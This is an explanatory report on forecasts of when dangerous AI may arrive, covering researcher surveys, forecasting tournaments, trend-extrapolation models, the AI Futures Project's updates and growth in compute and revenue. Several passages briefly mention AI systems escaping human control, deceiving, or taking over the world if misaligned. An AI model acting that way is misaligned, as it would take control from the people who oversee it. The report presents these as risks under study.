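# Short timeframes of AI risk: why the danger is expected within 5 to 25 years and how fast development shortens the time to prepare

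## What "5 to 25 years" refers to

Many researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) capable of catastrophic harm within years or a few decades, and they often estimate roughly 5 to 25 years. Catastrophic harm here means harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, and some researchers include human extinction. People might use AI to build weapons or attack computer networks, or AI systems might escape human control. The timeframe matters because remedies are also slow and might not be ready in time. Legislatures take years to pass and enforce laws, institutions take years to adjust, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable AI system will do what people want.

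The range is less exact than it sounds, because people have used it, or ranges close to it, for different events and counted from different years. It means little unless the reader knows the event and the starting year.

### Terms for dates and for levels of AI

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, ideally with a probability for each year, such as "a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2035." Lead time is the time between starting work on a measure and when it takes effect. A licensing law that takes three years to pass and two more to enforce has a lead time of five years. The policy horizon is the period in which people can still adopt a measure and have it take effect before the event it addresses. If the dangerous system arrives in 2034, the policy horizon for that law ends in 2029, because legislators who start later will not finish in time.

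Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the foundations of AI, told an interviewer on 6 October 2026 that perhaps one or two years remained to catch up on regulation, safety testing and social adaptation, if AI keeps improving fast and begins to help build its successors. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, he wants developers to prove that a leading AI system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must. A week earlier, *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported a warning from Hinton, other academics and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement.

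Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, so that a single system could do the work of a programmer, a tax adviser and a historian. Authors draw the line in different places. In her newsletter *Rising Tide*, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2025) mostly avoided the term because experts use it in so many ways. She preferred "human-level AI", which is vaguer but at least prompts people to ask "human-level at what?" The philosopher Toby Ord is less troubled by the vagueness. In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan for the cloud from the valley, and can agree afterwards that they have been through it, without agreeing on exactly where they entered it. Ord thinks we have already reached the cloud's edge. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued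 that the best current systems count as AGI, and although he sets the bar higher, he calls the matter debatable.

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, so that a century's worth of medical advances would take fifty years. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as physics and negotiation.

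Forecasters summarize the range of possible dates with a median, which has equal chances before and after it, and an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on each side. In his essay for Forethought, Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, or about 1 to 25 years. Reporting this forecast as "four years" leaves out most of it. Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, is even wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

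### Where the range comes from

Ten to twenty years used to count as a short timeline. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive within a decade or two and that, since preparations could take just as long, work should start at once. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would arrive in the next 30 years or so, and wanted to focus on present problems such as bias and surveillance. To show how bold the short view was, Toner cites a 2016 post that spends 8,500 words arguing only that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 exceeds 10%. Since then, many of the people with long timelines have shifted to what was once the short estimate, and now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

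That shift may be narrower than it looks from inside the field. One reader of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the people whose timelines had shortened were in technology circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them. The reader acknowledged that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but said that AI people might not know how hard physics is.

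In August 2017, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technology, gathered about twenty people in San Francisco from organisations such as Google Brain, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017) reports that their estimates of the time until AGI ranged from 0 to 80 years. Participants who answered 0 held that civilisation as a whole is already a superintelligence, or that some primitive AGI already existed. Many participants put significant probability on less than 25 years, and some on 5 to 10. A "seed AGI", a modest system that improves itself by rewriting its own code, might take 10 to 25 years.

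The participants distrusted these numbers. They worried about echo chambers, in which one person's guess gets repeated until it seems to be the view of several people, and they pointed out that the date depends partly on what researchers and governments choose to do. It was also unclear what the dates referred to, because the meeting started by defining AGI the way the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains. Some participants objected to treating the two as the same thing.

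The best-known version of the range dates from 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, had long believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. As far as he could tell, its makers had kept the basic design and only added computing power and more or better training. He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap. His new estimate for human-level AI was "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

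Hinton gave the same figure much less confidently. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a compilation posted on the forum LessWrong, traces how his view changed in spring 2023. In March he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might be 20 years or less. On 3 May he wrote on Twitter, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence." In September TIME reported that Hinton and Bengio both expected AI to outperform humans at all tasks within 5 to 20 years. Bengio told the magazine that they had reached their conclusions without talking to each other. Still, both were reacting to the same few systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

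"5 to 25 years" is a rounded summary of ranges given by several people, and does not come from any single study. Their ranges were about this wide but referred to slightly different events.

Any such range warrants caution because forecasters have favoured it for decades. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 dated predictions of human-comparable AI made since 1950 and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years ahead. The predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. A popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make a researcher's work look relevant but too distant to embarrass them during their career.

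Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column as showing whether each person was an expert, when it recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction. The predictions still clustered after the correction, with 36% falling 10 to 25 years ahead. But if forecasters were merely in the habit of saying "twenty years", their estimates would always stay the same number of years away, and Bengio and Hinton sharply shortened theirs after seeing particular systems. Armstrong and Sotala advise greatly widening the uncertainty around any AI timeline, which seems a better response to the pattern than rejecting the 2023 estimates.

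### The year in which the count starts

A range in years slides forward whenever somebody repeats it without its date.

| Year of the estimate | Range | Event | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (Duettmann) | 10 to 25 years | Self-improving "seed AGI" | 2027 to 2042 |
| 2023 (Bengio; also Hinton) | 5 to 20 years | Human-level AI | 2028 to 2043 |
| 2026 (the round phrase) | 5 to 25 years | Varies with the speaker | 2031 to 2051 |

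By late 2026, the near end of Bengio's window is about two years away, and a speaker who still says "5 to 20 years" has moved the forecast three years later, probably without meaning to. The forecasts in the first two rows fall on nearly the same calendar dates, although one sounds much more urgent. The events differ, so the comparison is loose, but some of the apparent shortening of timeframes between 2017 and 2023 reflects only the six years that passed.

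Forecasters also revise their estimates within their original ranges. Two years after his first estimate, Hinton saw "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less", according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*. Some forecasts are now shorter than five years. In November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, and Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, described that month's Hinton Lectures as a three-year alarm bell.

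### Capability, danger and harm

A forecast can predict when a capability will first exist, when AI could cause a catastrophe, or when a catastrophe will happen. These dates can be years apart and do not necessarily come in the expected order.

Bengio's estimate of 5 to 20 years was for human-level AI. In the same essay he feared catastrophic outcomes "within a few years", because a system need not match people at everything to do great damage. He argued that somebody could adapt an apparently harmless language model for malicious use with very little data and almost no money, and that the altered model would lower the skill an attacker needs. Carelessness, or loss of control over highly autonomous systems, could also end in disaster. In an interview with Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton similarly called the risks from people misusing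 AI more urgent than the risk that AI smarter than people might take over, which was the one he most wanted to warn about when he retired from Google in 2023.

A dangerous capability can also exist for a long time before it causes harm, or never cause any. Ord's threshold for transformative AI includes the power to take over the world if the system were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. A system with that power would pass the threshold even if it were well-behaved and did no harm. Hinton's recent estimates also treat the capability as more likely than extinction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton expects AI to surpass human intelligence within his remaining lifetime and sees a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years.

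### Harms before the range begins

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already hurt people daily. They then turn to the harms that experts still expect.

The researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and held three rounds, in September, October and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, but experts rated severity only for those in their own field. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than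 $100 billion in financial losses, or global democratic collapse.

Assuming companies and governments add no new precautions specific to AI, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in that period. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design, and 21% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% when the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Even then, five risks stayed above 10% and none dropped below 5%.

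The study's window ends in 2030, while a range of 5 to 25 years counted from 2026 begins in 2031. These experts therefore see considerable danger less than five years away. They could do so partly because the study has a broader idea of catastrophe than Hinton or Bengio. Its five persistent risks included environmental harm and rising inequality, neither of which requires AGI.

The percentages are averages of personal judgement, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the wording of the severity levels could move a risk across the 10% threshold. The panel did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding up the percentages would not give it, because the risks probably rise and fall together. The experts were also risk specialists without a forecasting record, and some had put themselves forward. Such people often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes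 than proven forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures for an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of them set the threshold at 800 million deaths, while the Delphi panel's was one million deaths or a large enough financial loss. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the people answering.

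## How arrival dates are forecast and how the forecasts have moved

Risk specialists and tournament forecasters disagree about when advanced AI will arrive and about how dangerous it is. Some of the disagreement about timing comes from their methods. A forecaster can survey AI researchers, collect predictions from people who compete to be accurate, or extend a measured trend until it crosses a threshold. The forecast dates have mostly moved earlier since 2022, but each method has weaknesses that can't be seen from the date alone.

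### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15% of those it reached, replied. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team told respondents to consider whether such machines would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted them, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

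Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival, and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047. In the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, it reached 50% in 2060. The date moved 13 years closer between the two surveys, and ChatGPT was released in that time.

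Before that, the date had barely moved despite six years of rapid progress in machine learning. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares a 2016 survey, which gave a date of 2058, with a new sample of researchers in 2019, who said 2060. Among people who answered both times, the combined date went from 2062 to 2076. The surveyed date then moved more than a decade earlier in a single year, so researchers do not seem firmly committed to these forecasts.

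The effect of wording is larger than any of these shifts. AI Impacts asked some of its 2023 respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence. This gap makes little sense, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation, so full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Quoting 2047 alone therefore leaves out a much later answer to nearly the same question.

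The averaging also involves choices. Three points do not determine a curve, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement. The results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. In an October 2026 survey, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026, *The AI expectations gap*) found that 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, which is a reason to trust their forecasts more, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress.

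AI Impacts ran a newer survey in late 2024, and its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". At least one of the survey's forecasts was far too late. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

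The researchers surveyed in 2023 also expected slow progress from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty. In some of the shortest forecasts from 2026, this step takes months.

### Tournaments and prediction sites

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people spent four months making forecasts and debating them in teams. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-run questions, and 89 were experts on AI or other risks. The tournament rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" as 2060 and the experts' as 2046.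 To count as advanced AI, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play.

These forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. They were also not very coherent. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Discussion did not reliably bring forecasters closer to agreement. During the tournament, the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI grew closer together, while those of the nine AI specialists spread further apart.

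Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, have moved much further. When the XPT closed, Metaculus users expected a weak form of AGI in 2028 and a strong form in 2040. A chart in Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought shows their average estimate of the time until AGI falling from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period. The passing of time accounts for only five years of that drop, and the other 40 reflect a change of mind. The site's estimate in that essay was still about five years, with a wide spread. Some XPT participants thought Metaculus users were too optimistic about AI progress, and people who choose to forecast AI in their spare time may well be.

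The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which follows experts, superforecasters and members of the public for three years. Its experts disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Wording is also a problem for panels. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, both of which had misdescribed the answers to a question that asked for a prediction of other people's judgements.

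### Models that extend a trend

Some forecasters measure how fast AI is improving and extrapolate the trend, rather than asking for a date directly. A common measure is the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a given reliability. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and suggests a median of three years until AGI at that pace. It also projects that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

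Extending the trend in time horizons is easier than deciding how long a time horizon an AI needs before it can replace programmers. Nobody knows whether it needs a month or ten years.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, built its AI Futures Model to forecast when effective compute will reach the level needed for an "Automated Coder". Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. An Automated Coder is an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model includes a feedback loop, in which AI that helps with research makes effective compute grow faster.

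At first the authors used time horizons to set the level needed. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added AI companies' revenue and their favourite measure, "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. The authors therefore extend the surplus, uplift minus 1, and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. If U is today's uplift, V the uplift of an Automated Coder and d the doubling time, the wait is

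d × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The surplus then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time, using other values that the authors discuss, shows which ones matter:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Approximate arrival |
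|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Surplus doubles every 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 instead of 2 | May 2030 |

The forecast depends heavily on today's uplift and only slightly on the threshold, but the evidence about today's uplift is poor. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 is an average of what Anthropic's employees said about themselves in April 2026, and people tend to overrate how much a tool speeds them up. The doubling time also involves a lot of personal judgement. The same employees' answers had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about two months.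 The forecasters raised this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to colleagues.

The full model usually gives somewhat different dates, because its doubling time shrinks as AI automates more of the work. Each author then combines the three versions using their own weights and adjusts the result by hand. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Halstead thought the model's chance of nearly 90% by January 2035 was overconfident and cut it to 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for shortages of training data and for mistakes that nobody had found yet. He had done the same with a previous model, which put a similar milestone in December 2028. He said 2030, and by August he considered his own date the better one.

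### The AI Futures Project's path through 2026

The group's forecasts first moved later. When *AI 2027* appeared in 2025, Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median had moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

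In 2026 the forecasts turned around.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mostly to time horizons. New models had stayed on the fast trend, and METR had revised its measurements. Kokotajlo now estimated that time horizons double every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

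They added that events seemed to be unfolding about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift, which is closer to what AI does in practice, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A co-author of the scenario replied that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. That is a fair answer, though revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies set aside for customers.

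The August update changed the medians less than the April update did, but from then on all the authors assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible. Previously, some had forecast what they thought would happen, and others what would happen if nobody hindered development. The forecast ranges were still wide. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

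Then, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by that date had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. The assumption that had pushed their dates back in December 2025 now looked wrong.

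The November forecast is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. AI reaches it roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now expect this in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow AI development substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

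They reached 2027 in several ways. Simple extrapolations, such as one based on the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also reran the full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later.

The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on one company's staff and data for evidence about that company. The simulations that were kept because they fit November could also be wrong about the following year. The forecasters had no firm explanation of why their model had failed, and described their analysis of the failure as highly preliminary. Still, their forecast had been too low, and there is no obvious reason to assume that the model's next error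 will be an overestimate.

### Forecasts that still spread over decades

Ord's distribution for transformative AI overlaps with the November forecast more than their medians suggest. In his essay for Forethought, he gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, but also about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. He argues that the range should be this wide because well-informed people from different fields have long disagreed, and anybody with a narrow forecast must believe that nearly all the others are mistaken. The individual forecasts are wide as well. In a set of leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI compiled in 2023, every 80% interval covered at least 50 years.

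For a longer forecast, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Between 2023 and early 2026, Erdil's forecast moved earlier and Kokotajlo's moved later, so the two were converging until Kokotajlo moved his earlier again. Ord wrote his essay months before METR's November report, which provides evidence mainly about the near end of his range and much less about how long the world would take to change if AI research stalled at some later obstacle.

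Some people who took the report seriously did not accept a date of 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier given a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

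Mowshowitz reports that many people remained sceptical of the new dates altogether. One reason for doubt is that when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate can move the date a lot. In the uplift table, a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 brings the Automated Coder forward by half a year. Another reason is that research might hit an obstacle that more coding cannot remove. Halstead had raised this possibility in August, suggesting that progress could slow if AI systems' judgement and reliability improved more slowly than their technical skill. Mowshowitz also thinks that many of the people who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier, since companies had been describing this acceleration for months.

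### Reading a skewed forecast

In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast 2028 as the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts, with a median of 2030 and a tail extending over decades. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential term, and the last column below shows what would remain if the current term ended without such AI.

| Period | Chance in early 2026 | Chance if it has not arrived by January 2029 |
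|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | none |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| The term after, to January 2037 | 13% | 18% |
| Later | 24% | 33% |

Arrival is most likely in the next term, even though the single most likely year falls in the current one, because the next term has four full years of fairly high probability and less than three years of the current term were left. The median also falls in the next term, but anyone who planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

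The last column shows how the forecast should change if nothing has happened by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo gave that outcome a 72% probability, so it would not prove him wrong, though someone who had heard only "2028" would conclude that it did. The chance of arrival in the following four years would rise to about half, and the chance of a wait beyond 2037 would rise from about a quarter to a third.

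By November he no longer held this forecast. Even the lowest figure in the group's range, 35% before 2028, is higher than the 28% he had given for the whole period until January 2029, although the 35% assumes no deliberate slowdown.

### How recent forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened since. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. When the leaders said something would happen in six months, it tended to take 6 to 18 months.

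Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters, but several of his forecasts were still far too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September, close to what he had expected for 2030. He predicted 23% on a programming benchmark by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% a year earlier. Most forecasters expected AI to handle three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast for their revenue was $225 billion, which may be too high.

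The record is good evidence that people who forecast AI benchmarks in 2025 were too cautious, and a reason to distrust anyone who dismissed the company leaders' predictions as hype. But it contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. Todd attributes much of his error to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Anyone who did the same would have guessed too low on every benchmark, so the many misses may amount to one mistake. People who always predict fast progress also look accurate when progress is fast, whether or not they have any special insight.

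Most of the cautious forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds none. AI has therefore exceeded expectations on benchmarks but not in its effects on the wider economy. This difference matters for transformative AI because people define it by its effects on the world.

Eighteen months provide very little evidence about a forecast that covers decades, and even three years would not provide much. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival before January 2029, and Ord's gave about 10% for a similar milestone over roughly the same period. Someone who trusts the two equally should shift only to 44% for Kokotajlo and 56% for Ord if nothing has arrived by then, and to 74% for Kokotajlo if it has. The November forecast is much easier to test, because its authors expect a superhuman AI researcher within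 13 months. They also want developers to pause or slow down before then, and if that happens, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

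## Growth in computing power, algorithms and investment

Forecasts that extend a trend in AI progress assume that its drivers will keep growing. So far the main drivers have been computing power, better algorithms and training data, and the money to pay for them. These have grown so fast that AGI within a few years is plausible. But such growth rates are hard to sustain much beyond 2030, which affects how likely AGI is to arrive in any given year.

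### Effective compute

Developers train a model by running many calculations on specialised chips, and more calculations usually make the model more capable. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the number of calculations used to train leading language models, known as training compute, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the chip performance a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying these two factors gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute.

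If a new algorithm or cleaner training data lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the calculations, the existing chips can do the work of three times as many. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain, which is three in this example.

Nobody knows the software rate well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given capability halves every 6 to 8 months, or a gain of roughly 3 to 4 times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. His figure includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Small differences in the yearly rate become huge after five years:

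| Yearly growth | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone, 5× | 5 | 125 | 3,125 |
| With software improving 2× | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| With software improving 3× | 15 | 3,375 | 760,000 |
| With software improving 10× | 50 | 125,000 | 310 million |
| With software improving 50× | 250 | 16 million | 1 trillion |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute grew by a factor of 100,000 to one million between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which came out about four years apart. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent passage, while GPT-4 could answer questions fluently in most fields. At the 3× software rate, the next five years would bring another increase of about that size.

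The software estimates are uncertain because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and because models soon reach the top score on benchmarks, which makes long-term comparisons difficult. Published estimates, including their error bars, range from growth of 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho says that one of his papers wrongly assumed every company's software was equally good at any given time, and that its growth rate might be as much as nine times too high.

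The table also treats hardware and software as independent, which they probably aren't. In an experiment Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. An invention like this can look like years of steady software progress because training runs keep getting bigger, and the gains would level off if the runs stopped growing. However, the experiment used small models, and applying its results to modern ones means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the remaining progress, and it is less clear that those gains depend on scale.

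### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers can also use compute after the initial training, for example for reinforcement learning on programming problems. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so a user can get a better answer by paying for more computation. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

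These methods have partly replaced larger training runs. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The long-run growth rate of 5 times a year is therefore a poor guide to any single year. Epoch AI also has little data on the closed models released since early 2025.

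All of these uses compete for the same chips, and serving customers takes up more of them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes demand for AI output as growing much faster than supply in May 2026. Hardware designed for running models has helped somewhat. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

### Revenue, investment and compute

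Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better models. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, track the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Companies with revenue above $1 billion rarely double it in a year.

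Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the three months to September, up 47% from the previous quarter, when it had risen 144%. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of that $17 billion on compute and infrastructure. The company made an operating loss, mainly because compute rented at short notice was expensive. It has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

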